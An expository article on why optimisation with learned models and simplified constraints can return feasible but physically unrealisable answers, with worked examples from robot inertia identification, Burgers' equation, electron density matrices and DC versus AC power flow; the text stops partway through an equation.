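# Physical plausibility in optimisation with learned models: why feasible solutions can be physically unrealistic

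## Optimisation problems, models and the physical systems they describe

Optimisation uses calculation to search for the best available choice, such as the wing shape with the least drag or the cheapest way to run a set of power stations. The calculation relies on a description of the physical system, which may be a set of equations, a computer program or a model learned from data. Every such description leaves something out, so the best choice according to the description may be impossible to build or may behave differently in reality.

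A thrown ball shows the difficulty. Suppose someone throws it upward at 10 m/s from a ledge 15 m above the ground. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s² and no air resistance, its height after t seconds is 15 + 10t − 5t², and it reaches the ground when 15 + 10t − 5t² = 0. Dividing by −5 gives t² − 2t − 3 = 0, or (t − 3)(t + 1) = 0, so the solutions are t = 3 and t = −1. Only t = 3 is a landing, because the ball had not yet left the hand at t = −1.

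The root at −1 is the time at which a ball would have had to leave the ground, at 20 m/s, to pass the ledge at t = 0 rising at 10 m/s. From then on, its flight would be identical to that of the thrown ball. UCF's *Free Fall*, a chapter of an online physics textbook, works through a similar case with roots of −5 s and 4 s and rejects the negative one because it falls before the release. The equation does not include the condition t ≥ 0, which comes from the physics of the throw. It also leaves out the ground, so at t = 4 it puts the ball 25 m below the surface.

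### The form of an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem has three ingredients. The design variables are the numbers that the optimiser may change, collected in a list x. The objective f(x) is a single number that ranks one choice against another. The constraints are conditions on x. An equality constraint fixes some quantity at a value, and an inequality constraint sets a limit on it. Martins and Ning (2022), in *Engineering Design Optimization*, write the general problem in this way:

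minimise f(x)
subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for j = 1, …, m
and hₗ(x) = 0 for l = 1, …, p

*Convex optimization problems*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, uses the same form. This form also covers maximisation, since f is largest where −f is smallest. Limits on the variables, such as a minimum thickness, are simple inequality constraints.

The feasible set contains all candidates that satisfy the constraints as written. Much of the confusion about unrealistic answers arises because "feasible" in everyday English means that somebody could do it, which the optimisation term does not imply. Suppose an engineer looks for the earliest time at which the ball is at ground level by minimising t subject to 15 + 10t − 5t² = 0. The feasible set is {−1, 3}, and a correct optimiser returns −1. Adding the inequality −t ≤ 0 shrinks the feasible set to {3}, so the optimiser returns the realistic answer, 3.

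### What the constraints allow and what can exist

Let F be the feasible set and R the set of realisable candidates, meaning those that match at least one physical object, state or process that could exist. For the throw, −1 is in F but not in R. Physically unrealistic "solutions" come from points like this.

A candidate must include both a design and the properties computed for it. A candidate wing, for example, is a shape together with the drag the model predicts for it. If a workshop can make the shape but the shape's real drag is 20% higher than predicted, no object has both that shape and the predicted drag, so the candidate lies outside R. How closely the predicted and real values must match depends on the use. Even t = 3 ignores air resistance, so a real ball would land at a slightly different time, but the difference matters little to someone waiting to catch it.

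Nobody can write down R in full for a system of any complexity; otherwise, engineers would use it as the constraints. A candidate is physically plausible when the available evidence makes it likely to be realisable, a judgement that can be wrong. In one task from *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic shape optimisation, optimisers reshaped a car to minimise its drag coefficient, a standard measure of air resistance. All the optimisers reported very low drag, but the rear of the resulting cars visibly drooped. These cars were in F because the written problem had no explicit constraint on rear ground clearance. *ShapeBench* classes such low-clearance shapes as aerodynamically favourable but physically implausible, and proposes adding the missing constraint.

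F can also be too small. Martins and Ning warn against bounds tighter than the physics requires, because they exclude better designs that could be built. This mistake reduces performance but does not produce a false answer, so points in F but outside R are a greater concern.

### Why search finds the unrealistic points

Unrealisable points may make up so small a fraction of F that a thousand random draws would miss them, but an optimiser can still find one because it does not draw at random. Martins and Ning state the general rule that removing constraints enlarges the feasible region, and the optimum usually improves or at least stays the same. The best objective value over all of F is therefore never worse than the best over the part of F that lies in R. If it is strictly better, the point that achieves it must lie outside R. This can happen even when the optimiser works correctly, and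 a weaker optimiser might miss the unrealisable point by luck.

A strict improvement is common because physical limits tend to reduce performance. Strength requires material, which adds weight, so a description that omits the strength limit allows a lighter design. Martins and Ning give the example of a weight minimisation with no lower bound on thickness, where "negative sizes yield negative weight". A steel sheet of one square metre and 1 mm thickness has a mass of about 7.9 kg. The same formula gives about −7.9 kg at −1 mm, and an even lower value at −2 mm.

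Omitting a constraint sometimes does no harm. If the engineer asks for the latest time at which the ball is at ground level, the answer is 3 with or without t ≥ 0. Because the same incomplete constraints can work for one objective and fail for another, a model's past good answers are limited reassurance about a new objective. Martins and Ning also observe that a constraint could be removed without changing the solution if it is inactive at the optimum, meaning that the optimum satisfies it with room to spare. In the ball example, t = 3 satisfies t ≥ 0 with three seconds to spare, yet dropping the condition moves the earliest time from 3 to −1. The observation is therefore safe to rely on only when the search stays near the optimum rather than scanning all of F.

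### Simulators, surrogates and gradients

One line of algebra describes the ball, but to describe the air around a car, engineers need a simulator, a program that approximately computes a system's behaviour from equations of physics. RWTH Aachen's *Introduction*, a course text on modelling, distinguishes the mathematical model, which is the set of equations, from the computational model, which combines those equations with a numerical scheme that turns them into arithmetic a computer can carry out. A simulation is the use of the computational model on a specific scenario.

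The scheme adds its own errors. A crude simulator of the ball could hold the speed constant during each time step and then lower it to account for gravity. The exact answer for the landing time is 3 s, but this simulator gives about 3.08 s with steps of 0.1 s and about 3.01 s with steps of 0.01 s. For a solid body or a flow, a mesh of small cells serves the same purpose as the time steps. The US National Academies define solution verification as measuring the difference between the computed solution and the solution of the mathematical model, and validation as measuring the difference between the computed quantities and the true physical ones. A ball simulator with very fine steps would do well in verification but still get the landing time wrong in a strong wind.

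A detailed simulation can take hours, and an optimiser may need thousands of them, so engineers use a surrogate, a fast model that stands in for the simulator or for an experiment. Martins and Ning compare a surrogate to a curve fit in their chapter *Surrogate-Based Optimization* (2022). The engineer runs the simulator on a sample of designs, and the pairs of design and result become the training data. The engineer then fits the surrogate to these pairs and uses it to predict results for designs that nobody has simulated. In many procedures, the engineer simulates the designs that the optimiser selects, adds the results to the training data and fits the surrogate again. In others, the surrogate stays fixed.

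The surrogate is often a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable parameters φ. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, give the usual recipe. Training adjusts φ until the average squared difference between the predictions f_φ(xᵢ) and the recorded results yᵢ is as small as possible. After that φ stays fixed and the design x moves, by repeated steps of the form

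x_new = x_old + η ∇f_φ(x_old)

where η sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇f_φ is the gradient, the list of slopes of f_φ with respect to each design variable, which points in the direction of fastest increase. The height of the ball makes a small example. Its slope at time t is 10 − 10t. Starting from t = 0 with η = 0.05, the steps lead to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards t = 1, where the ball is at its highest point, 20 m.

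Search without gradients is possible, but the number of function evaluations it needs grows quickly with the number of variables. In a comparison by Martins and Ning, gradient-based search went from 67 to 206 function evaluations as the number of variables increased, while gradient-free search went from 103 to more than 32,000. Surrogates are smooth and their gradients take little computation, which explains much of their appeal. However, a search that uses these gradients follows improvements in the surrogate's predictions, whether they reflect real performance or errors in the surrogate.

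Ranking designs by predicted score adds to the problem even when the search uses no gradients. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that search for better designs, writes the surrogate's score for a design as sᵢ = yᵢ + εᵢ, where yᵢ is the true performance and εᵢ is the error. Even if the errors average zero over randomly chosen designs, picking the highest sᵢ favours a large positive error as much as a large true score. Good accuracy on test data does not prevent this. *HFORD* (2026), a study of on-chip components for millimetre-wave circuits, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target according to the surrogate but misses it badly in the electromagnetic solver, although the surrogate had predicted well on held-out data.

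### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every output must satisfy, up to numerical precision. A soft constraint allows violations but adds a penalty to the objective for them. In the earliest-landing problem, suppose the height equation is a hard constraint and t ≥ 0 is a soft one, with a penalty of wt² when t is negative. The candidate t = −1 then scores −1 + w and t = 3 scores 3, so the optimiser still returns −1 for every weight w below 4. The penalty has to exceed the improvement in the objective that the violation allows, and modellers seldom know that improvement in advance.

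Making the constraint hard removes the need to choose weights. It keeps the answer inside F, but whether F agrees with R still depends on what the constraints require. A car optimiser that enforces every constraint exactly will still produce the drooping rear if none of them covers ground clearance.

### Two kinds of learned optimisation

Learned optimisation can mean using a learned model to search for solutions, as Kim and colleagues describe. Their review covers the strict version, in which no new simulations or experiments can be run during the search, so it must rely on existing data. The term can also mean training a model to output solutions directly. For example, a power grid operator might give such a model the next hour's demand and immediately receive generator settings, without running a search at that moment.

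*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) distinguishes two ways of training a model to predict solutions to optimisation problems. In regression-based training, a conventional optimiser first solves many example problems, and the model learns to reproduce the solutions. Objective-based training needs no solved examples, because it evaluates the objective on the model's own answers and uses the gradients to adjust the model's parameters. The objective value may itself come from a surrogate, which combines the risks of both learned models. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), one network generates laser pulses for fusion experiments and a surrogate predicts their outcome. The paper identifies the primary risk as the generator meeting the training target through errors in the surrogate and so producing a physically misleading pulse.

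*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "learned optimization" in a different sense, to mean trained networks that themselves run a search.

### Where physics can drop out

An optimisation can depart from the physical system it describes in five ways. The variables may admit values that no object has, such as a negative thickness. The constraints may omit or simplify a physical law. The numerical method may distort the result. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, changing the mesh changed the computed stress in a ceramic layer by −15.9% to +15.1% for some designs. The learned model may be inaccurate for the designs the search reaches. In the same study's first round, the surrogate underestimated the stress by about a quarter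 for the designs selected for the lowest stress. Finally, the output of a generative model may be unusable as it stands. When *EngiBench* (2025), a collection of engineering design problems, tested generated wing sections in a simulator, the simulation failed to run for about 30% of those from a standard generative network, against 1.4% of those from a network tailored to wing-section geometry.

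## When numbers satisfy the equations but no physical object matches them

A negative thickness is easy to spot, but other impossible values look ordinary, and a program can compute with them without raising an error. An engineer can recognise them only by knowing which values real objects can have. For the inertia of a single rigid body, a few lines describe those values exactly.

### The ten inertial parameters

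A rigid body's response to forces depends on ten numbers: its mass m, the three components of h = mc (where c is the position of the centre of mass), and the six independent entries of the symmetric 3 × 3 rotational inertia matrix I, which describes how strongly the body resists being spun about each axis. Two bodies with the same ten numbers move identically under the same forces, even if their shapes differ.

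Robot controllers use these numbers to work out the torque each motor should apply. When the design drawings are missing, or the robot has picked up an unknown load, engineers estimate the numbers from recorded motion. The torques τ are linear in the parameters, so τ = Yπ, where π lists the parameters of all the robot's links and Y is a matrix computed from the measured positions, velocities and accelerations. The usual estimate is the least-squares fit over the recorded samples k:

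minimise over π: Σₖ ‖Yₖπ − τₖ‖²

This problem has no constraints, so any list of real numbers of the right length is feasible. Wensing, Kim and Slotine (2017) point out in *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* that the best-fitting list may therefore not correspond to any physical system.

*Identification of Fully Physical Consistent Inertial Parameters using Optimization on Manifolds* (Traversaro, Brossette and colleagues, 2016) reports an example from the humanoid robot iCub. The researchers locked the elbow, wrist and hand so that everything beyond a force sensor in the upper arm moved as one rigid body, then recorded movements at five speeds. In the slowest run, where each movement took 10 s, least squares gave a sensible mass of 1.836 kg but a moment of inertia about one axis of −0.129 kg m². A body with a negative moment of inertia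 would turn backwards when pushed. The slow movements involved very little angular acceleration, so the force readings contained almost no information about rotational inertia and could not rule out absurd values.

### Semi-consistency and full consistency

An obvious remedy is to require a positive mass and a positive definite inertia matrix I_C about the centre of mass. Positive definite means that the energy of rotation, ½ωᵀI_Cω, is above zero for every spin ω other than zero. Wensing and colleagues call parameters that meet this requirement semi-consistent. (Traversaro and colleagues call nearly the same condition "physical consistency", following earlier work.)

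Full consistency asks for more: some density ρ, nowhere negative, must produce all ten numbers through

m = ∫ρ dV, h = ∫xρ dV, I = ∫(|x|²𝟏 − xxᵀ)ρ dV

where x is the position of each bit of mass and 𝟏 is the identity matrix. This is realisability in exact form, because a non-negative density describes a possible distribution of mass, and without one there is no object.

The two conditions differ. With suitably turned axes, any inertia matrix reduces to three principal moments J₁, J₂ and J₃. Suppose a fit returns 1, 1 and 3 kg m². The energy of rotation is ½(ω₁² + ω₂² + 3ω₃²), which is always positive, so the parameters are semi-consistent and a simulator of the body's motion would run smoothly. To see what is wrong, write the moments in terms of the density, with distances measured from the centre of mass:

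J₁ = ∫(y² + z²)ρ dV, J₂ = ∫(x² + z²)ρ dV, J₃ = ∫(x² + y²)ρ dV

Let L_x = ∫x²ρ dV be the spread of mass along the first axis, and define L_y and L_z in the same way. Then J₁ = L_y + L_z, J₂ = L_x + L_z and J₃ = L_x + L_y, so J₁ + J₂ − J₃ = 2L_z. Since L_z is the integral of a squared distance times a non-negative density, it cannot be negative, and therefore J₁ + J₂ ≥ J₃. The same argument gives J₁ + J₃ ≥ J₂ and J₂ + J₃ ≥ J₁. These are called the triangle inequalities because the side lengths of a triangle also obey them.

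If the moments are 1, 1 and 3, the first two add up to less than the third. Solving for the spreads gives L_x = 1.5, L_y = 1.5 and L_z = −0.5, so the mass would need a negative average squared distance from the centre along the third axis.

Conversely, Traversaro and colleagues prove that a body exists whenever the spreads and the mass are positive, by constructing a uniform box with half-sides √(3L_x/m), √(3L_y/m) and √(3L_z/m). With a mass of 3 kg and moments of 1, 1 and 1.5 kg m², the spreads are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the box measures about 1.73 by 1.73 by 1 m. With the same mass and moments of 1, 1 and 3 kg m², the half-thickness would be √−0.5, which is not a real number.

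### The condition as a matrix inequality

Traversaro and colleagues kept their fits realisable by optimising over the spreads rather than the moments and requiring the spreads to be non-negative. The optimisation must also search over rotations, which makes it non-convex, so a solver can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Wensing and colleagues found a form without this drawback. They collect the spreads in the mass covariance matrix

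Σ_C = ½ tr(I_C)𝟏 − I_C

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the moments 1, 1 and 3, half the trace is 2.5, and subtracting each moment from it gives the diagonal 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The triangle inequalities hold exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. One obstacle remains, since I_C is not linear in the ten parameters: computing it from I involves the product hhᵀ divided by m. They therefore measure the spreads from a fixed point on the link instead, which gives Σ = ½ tr(I)𝟏 − I, and combine them with h and m in a 4 × 4 matrix, the pseudo-inertia:

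P(π) = [ Σ  h ; hᵀ  m ]

Every entry of P(π) is linear in π. P is positive definite exactly when m > 0 and Σ − hhᵀ/m, which equals Σ_C, is positive definite, by a standard theorem on block matrices. The single linear matrix inequality P(π) ≻ 0 is therefore equivalent to full consistency, except that it excludes limiting cases such as an infinitely thin plate.

The set it defines is convex, which makes physical sense because blending the densities of two possible bodies gives a third possible body. In least squares over a convex set, every local optimum is also a global optimum, and semidefinite programming, a standard method, finds the best overall fit.

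Fully consistent parameters can still describe a body that would not fit inside the robot's casing. If the link lies within a known ellipsoid, one more linear inequality on P determines whether some mass distribution inside that ellipsoid has the given parameters.

Wensing and colleagues tested the constraints on one leg of the MIT Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot. They modelled the leg as six bodies (three links and three motor rotors) and swung the foot over an imaginary ellipsoidal shell while recording 1,000 samples a second. The fit used 10,000 samples, took 1.67 s on a 2011 laptop and satisfied every constraint. On the next 10,000 samples, the predicted torques had an overall root-mean-square error of 1.46 N m; the estimated friction at the three joints was 3.12, 1.25 and 0.95 N m. Tighter constraints also reduced errors on new data when there were few training samples. The experiment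 covered only one leg and one kind of movement, and the torques came from motor commands rather than torque sensors, so it shows that the constraints are practical and gives a first indication that they improve accuracy.

Parameters that are physically possible can still be wrong for the body being measured. In the slowest iCub run, the fully consistent fit gave a moment of inertia of 0.215 kg m² about one axis, compared with 0.037 kg m² in the fastest run. The constraint ruled out impossible values, but it could not make up for the information missing from the slow movements.

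The condition is now used more widely. *Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) applies it to objects that a robot picks up, and *PRIME* (2026) uses a parametrisation that guarantees that the condition holds for legged and humanoid robots.

### Good predictions from an impossible model

Least squares can give a robot arm an inertia that no physical arm could have, and an engineer might accept it if the model predicted torques well. In *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026) fitted the parameters of CRANE-X7, an inexpensive arm with seven joints, under 160 conditions (40 trajectories at four sampling intervals). In 93 of them, plain least squares gave an inertia matrix for the whole arm that was not positive definite at some pose on the recorded trajectory. When they checked the estimates over a much wider range of poses, only 30 of the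 160 passed.

The faults were hard to detect from the torque predictions. Oaki and colleagues took four faulty models and compared each, at its worst pose, with a corrected model. For random accelerations, the predicted torques typically differed by only 2.3% to 6.6%. For acceleration in one direction, however, the difference was 244% to 637%, and the predicted torque had the wrong sign.

If the modelled inertia has the wrong sign, a controller that multiplies it by a desired acceleration to get a torque will make the motors push the arm away from its target. Let μ be the ratio of modelled to true inertia in the affected direction. The position error evolves according to the roots of s² + μK_d s + μK_p = 0, where K_d and K_p are positive control gains. The product of the roots is μK_p, so if μ is negative, one root is positive and the error grows exponentially whatever the gains. With typical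 gains, Oaki and colleagues calculated growth times of 3 to 10 milliseconds. They used linearised equations at fixed poses, with the corrected model in place of the true inertia, and did not let the error grow this way on the real arm.

The faulty poses made up between 0.025% and 0.73% of the range, so a short test run could easily miss them. Oaki and colleagues accepted their final model only after checking 221,875 poses. That model still gives the last link an inertia of −3.7 × 10⁻⁵ kg m² about its own axis, which no link can have. The motor's rotor has a much larger inertia, which hides the defect in the matrix for the whole arm. The model may therefore suit a controller that uses only that matrix, but not a simulator that requires each link to be realisable.

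### Burgers' equation and the entropy condition

Inertia is a list of numbers, but an entire motion can also satisfy its equations without being realisable. Burgers' equation, a much simplified model of a fluid moving along a line, gives a case that one can check by hand. With u(x, t) as the velocity at position x and time t, the equation is

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0

Suppose that at time zero, u = −1 to the left of x = 0 and u = +1 to the right, so the two halves of the fluid are moving apart. One candidate solution is that u never changes, so the jump stays at x = 0.

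At the jump u has no derivative, so the equation as written does not apply there. Mathematicians replace it by a statement about regions. Over any interval from a to b, the total of u may change only through what flows in and out at the ends:

d/dt ∫ₐᵇ u dx = u(a)²/2 − u(b)²/2

A function that obeys this balance over every interval and every stretch of time is a weak solution. For the standing jump, if a is to the left of zero and b is to the right, nothing inside the interval changes, so the left-hand side is zero. The inflow is (−1)²/2 = ½ and the outflow is 1²/2 = ½, so the right-hand side is also zero, and the standing jump is an exact weak solution.

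The other candidate is a spreading wave: u = −1 for x < −t, u = x/t between −t and t, and u = +1 for x > t. In the middle part, the time derivative of u is −x/t² and the derivative of u²/2 with respect to x is x/t², so they cancel. The wave starts from the same state and satisfies the same conservation law, so the law alone is not enough to choose between the two.

The entropy condition makes the decision. One version, due to the mathematician Kružkov, uses the quantity |u − c| for every constant c. For this example c = 0 is enough. The quantity |u| travels with a flux q equal to u²/2 when u is positive and −u²/2 when u is negative, and the condition is

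d/dt ∫ₐᵇ |u| dx + q(b) − q(a) ≤ 0

Under this condition, |u| can be lost inside an interval but not created. For the standing jump, the integral is constant, q(b) = ½ and q(a) = −½, so the left-hand side is 0 + ½ + ½ = 1. The jump would have to create |u| at a rate of 1, which violates the condition. For the spreading wave, the integral falls at a rate of 1 as the slope widens, so the left-hand side is −1 + 1 = 0 and the wave satisfies the condition.

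The condition still allows some jumps. If the two sides are swapped, so that u = +1 on the left and −1 on the right, the standing jump gives 0 − ½ − ½ = −1, which satisfies the condition. Fluid then runs into the jump from both sides and keeps it steep, as in a shock wave.

The physical reason is that Burgers' equation in this form leaves out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Real fluids always have some, and it smooths out any jump that the surrounding flow does not keep steep. The entropy condition selects the solution that remains as viscosity approaches zero. For gases, the link to physics is more direct. *Physics-informed neural networks for inverse problems in supersonic flows* (2022) builds the condition from the gas's specific entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics governs.

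Whether the condition selects a single solution depends on the equations. For a single conserved quantity, exactly one weak solution satisfies Kružkov's condition for all c, and De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro (2022) start from this theorem in *wPINNs*. For systems such as the equations of gas flow, an entropy inequality gives a physical reason to reject a candidate, but more than one may satisfy it, as Oubarka, Kissami and colleagues (2026) note in *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws*.

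A common numerical check, which measures the equation's residual at sample points, can wrongly accept the standing jump. The jump is constant on either side of zero, so its residual is exactly zero everywhere except at x = 0. Adding the entropy inequality rules it out. In *Estimatable variation neural networks and their application to scalar hyperbolic conservation laws* (2024), networks trained with the inequality produced the spreading wave from this starting state in every run.

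### Electron pairs that no molecule can contain

The conditions for inertia and for Burgers' equation are exact and quick to check. In quantum chemistry, an exact condition can be defined, but nobody has a fast general way to test it.

To predict the properties of a molecule, chemists look for its ground state, the state of lowest energy. The size of the full description of N electrons grows exponentially with N. But because electrons interact only in pairs, the energy is a linear function of the two-electron reduced density matrix, a much smaller table that describes the joint state of a pair after averaging over all the other electrons. An apparent shortcut is to skip the full description and choose the matrix that gives the lowest energy.

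The matrix has to come from some state of all N electrons. This requirement, which chemists call N-representability, is realisability for electron pairs. An example shows what happens without it. Three electrons can occupy levels with energies 0, 1 and 2, and we ignore spin and the repulsion between electrons. The Pauli principle allows one electron per level, so the true minimum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Each electron belongs to two pairs, so the total is also half the sum of the three pair energies, ½(1 + 2 + 3) = 3.

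If the only requirement is that the matrix describe a valid state of two electrons, the minimisation gives every pair the lowest-energy state, with one electron at level 0 and the other at level 1. Each pair has energy 1, so the total is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, half the true value. This would put 1.5 electrons in each of the two lowest levels. Adding the rule of at most one electron per level restores the correct answer of 3.

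For electrons that repel one another, the matrices must satisfy further conditions, and a manageable set of necessary conditions generally leaves some physically impossible matrices in the feasible set. Because these extra matrices enlarge the set, the computed minimum energy is either equal to the true minimum or below it. *Variational approach for the electronic structure calculation* (2010) reports that early attempts failed in this way, obtaining very low energies.

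Liu, Christandl and Verstraete, in *N-representability is QMA-complete*, give strong reasons to doubt that chemists will ever find a complete set of conditions that a computer can check quickly. They introduce the difficulty with ordinary probabilities. Their example has three variables, a, b and c, each equal to +1 or −1, and requires the two members of every pair to be opposite. Each pair is possible by itself, but if a differs from b and b differs from c, then a equals c. If the energy is ab + bc + ac, the impossible pairs give −3, while the lowest energy of any real assignment is −1. With many variables, deciding whether a set of pair probabilities can all hold at once is already NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists expect none.

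Testing whether a matrix is representable is QMA-complete for electrons. QMA is the class of problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution supplied as a quantum state, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Liu and colleagues argue that, because the representable matrices form a convex set and the energy is linear, anyone with a fast test for representability could combine it with a standard convex optimisation method to find ground-state energies. Other researchers had already proved that finding these energies is QMA-hard, so the test must be QMA-hard too.

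*Learning, Optimizing, and Simulating Fermions with Quantum Computers* (2023) concludes that the problem is intractable in general, even for a large, perfect quantum computer. The result concerns the hardest cases, so particular molecules may be much easier. The corresponding question for single electrons is easy because the answer depends only on the eigenvalues of the one-electron matrix.

### Five senses of "unrealistic"

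People call a computed answer unrealistic for at least five reasons, and a constraint can address some of them much better than others.

A feasible solution may break a law of physics, for example by describing an engine that delivers more energy than it takes in. If the problem includes the quantities in the law, a constraint can express the law directly, such as energy out ≤ energy in. Some laws, such as the entropy condition, apply to every region of space and stretch of time, so a computer can enforce them only at a finite number of places or through a suitable numerical method.

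A solution may match no physical object even though it breaks no law of motion. A simulated body with principal moments 1, 1 and 3 would conserve energy and angular momentum, but no arrangement of mass has those moments. The pseudo-inertia condition expresses this constraint exactly and takes little computation to check. Other exact conditions, such as N-representability, can be too hard to check.

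A solution can also be physically possible but unstable. A pencil balanced on its point satisfies the equations of static equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance topples it. Forces balance in both stable and unstable equilibria, so the constraint also has to cover what happens after a small push, for example by requiring that the potential energy rise in every direction. In contrast, the accepted CRANE-X7 model passed the test meant to prevent unstable control even though its last link was physically impossible.

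A design may obey physics and still be impossible to manufacture with a given process. A milling machine cannot cut a sealed hollow ball from a solid block of steel, because the tool cannot reach the cavity, but a workshop can make one by welding two half-shells together. Engineers can include the limits of a particular process as constraints on wall thickness or tool access, but they have to rewrite these constraints when the process changes.

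Finally, an answer may be unusual but physically possible. A body with moments of inertia 1, 1 and 1.99 would look odd among data on compact machine parts, but it satisfies the triangle inequalities, and a thin disc comes close to it. An engineer can constrain the search to stay near familiar designs, but this constraint measures similarity to past examples rather than physical possibility. It would exclude the thin disc, and some other surprising designs have also turned out to be possible.

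## Constraints simplified to make a problem solvable

Engineers who know the right condition add it to prevent a robot model from having a negative moment of inertia. In other problems, they know all the physics but deliberately leave some of it out because the full problem takes too long to solve. The value of the answer then depends on how the simplified feasible set F relates to R, the set of realisable candidates.

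### Relaxation, restriction and approximation

Suppose a robot arm can reach any point on a table within 1 m of its shoulder. With the shoulder at the origin, the reachable region R is the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. If the optimiser accepts only linear constraints, the engineer might replace the disc with a square, |x| ≤ a and |y| ≤ a.

With a = 1, the square contains the disc. This is a relaxation: it enlarges the feasible set, so its best value is at least as good as the true one. If the task is to maximise x + y, the optimiser returns the corner (1, 1), with a value of 2. That corner is 1.41 m from the shoulder, which is beyond the arm's reach, and the true maximum of x + y is about 1.41. The relaxed solution therefore gives only an upper bound of 2 on the value the arm can achieve.

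With a = 0.7, the square lies inside the disc, so this is a restriction and all its answers are reachable. Maximising x + y over the square gives 1.4, almost the true maximum, but maximising x alone gives 0.7, although the arm can reach 1. A restriction may also leave no candidates, for example if the task requires x ≥ 0.8.

With a = 0.85, the square only approximates the reachable set, and neither contains the other. The square includes unreachable corners 1.20 m from the origin but excludes the reachable point (0.95, 0). It overestimates the maximum of x + y, at 1.7, and underestimates the maximum of x, at 0.85. Without a separate error estimate, the computed value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true maximum.

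A relaxation is exact if at least one of its optimal solutions lies in R. The square with a = 1 is exact for maximising x, since (1, 0) is both optimal and reachable. However, every other point on the right-hand edge is also optimal, so a solver may return (1, 1), which is unreachable. An exact relaxation therefore gives the correct optimal value but does not guarantee a realisable solution.

An approximation can also miss R completely, as happens in a calculation that electricity markets run every few minutes.

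### AC and DC optimal power flow

Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. The chosen outputs are called the dispatch, and finding them for a given network is called the optimal power flow problem.

Most grids carry alternating current (AC). At each bus, a connection point such as a substation, the voltage oscillates 50 or 60 times a second. The voltage has a magnitude v and a phase angle, which measures how far its oscillation is ahead of the oscillation at a reference bus. The part of the power that does work, such as heating a room, is called active power. The rest, called reactive power, flows back and forth and delivers no energy on average, but its current uses some of the lines' capacity.

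AC optimal power flow minimises the cost of generation subject to limits on generators, voltages and lines. Active and reactive power must also balance at every bus. For a line with resistance r and reactance x (its opposition to changes in current), the active power entering at bus 1 is

P₁₂ = g v₁² − g v₁v₂ cos θ + b v₁v₂ sin θ

where θ is the difference in angle between the two ends, g = r/(r² + x²) and b = x/(r² + x²). The products, sines and cosines make the problem non-convex.

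DC optimal power flow still describes an AC grid, but its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, sets out the assumptions behind it. On transmission lines, resistance is usually much smaller than reactance, so g becomes 0 and b becomes 1/x. The angle differences are usually below 30°, so θ in radians replaces sin θ and 1 replaces cos θ. At 30° the first substitution is about 5% too high and the second about 15%; at 6° both errors are below 1%. Voltage magnitudes stay close to their standard value, so v becomes 1. Finally, reactive flows are small compared with active ones, so a limit on active power replaces the limit on current. The equation for the line then shrinks to

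P₁₂ = θ/x

This equation is linear, which makes the problem convex and fast to solve. Speed matters because markets often clear every 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025).

### A grid with two buses

Suppose one generator supplies one load through a line with resistance r = 0.01 and reactance x = 0.1. The load draws no reactive power. Engineers express these quantities relative to reference values, so a load of 1.00 might mean 100 MW.

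In the DC model, the generator must produce exactly 1.00, and the angle difference is 0.1 radians, or 5.73°. In the AC model with a voltage of 1 at the load, the current is 1.00/1 = 1, and the line turns r × 1² = 0.01 into heat. The generator must therefore produce 1.01, and the angle difference is 5.65°. The DC model comes within about 1% of both values, but its dispatch of 1.00 cannot serve the full load because it omits the line loss.

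Changing the voltages does not solve the problem. If both may vary by up to 5% from 1, the loss ranges from 0.0093 to 0.0111, so the generator can serve the load with any output between 1.0093 and 1.0111. The DC feasible set contains only 1.00, which is close to this range but outside it.

### Baker's proof

A dispatch is AC feasible if the AC power flow equations have a solution with every generator's active output fixed at its dispatched value. Baker shows that, in any grid where power flows and causes losses, no dispatch that is feasible under the DC approximation is AC feasible.

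In the DC model, a line delivers at one end exactly what it takes in at the other. When one adds up the power balances of all the buses, the flows cancel in pairs, and total generation equals total load. In the AC model, the power entering a line at its two ends adds up to

P₁₂ + P₂₁ = g(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos θ)

The expression in brackets equals the squared difference between the two voltages. It is zero only if the voltages are identical, in which case no current flows. Otherwise it is positive, so total generation must exceed total load. The outputs in a DC-feasible dispatch add up to exactly the load, so they cannot meet this requirement. The argument does not depend on cost, so it rules out every DC-feasible dispatch, not just the cheapest.

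Baker also solved both problems for 5,000 random load patterns on a standard test grid with 14 buses. Total generation was always higher in the AC solution, and the gap widened as the load grew because losses grow faster than the load. In the two-bus grid, with the voltage at the load held at 1, doubling the load doubles the current and quadruples the loss, raising it from 1% of the load to 2%.

The proof concerns exact equality, so it does not show whether the gap is large enough to matter to an operator. Baker also remarks that real power flows always obey physics. If generators produce slightly too little, the missing energy comes at first from their spinning rotors, which slow down until automatic controls raise the output. The grid ends up in a state that satisfies the AC equations but differs from the planned one.

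Many market operators add estimated losses to the DC model. Baker extends the claim to such corrected dispatches with an argument about individual buses, but this part does not hold as printed. With voltages of 1 and small angles, the active power leaving bus i is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ − Σⱼ gᵢⱼ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼθᵢⱼ

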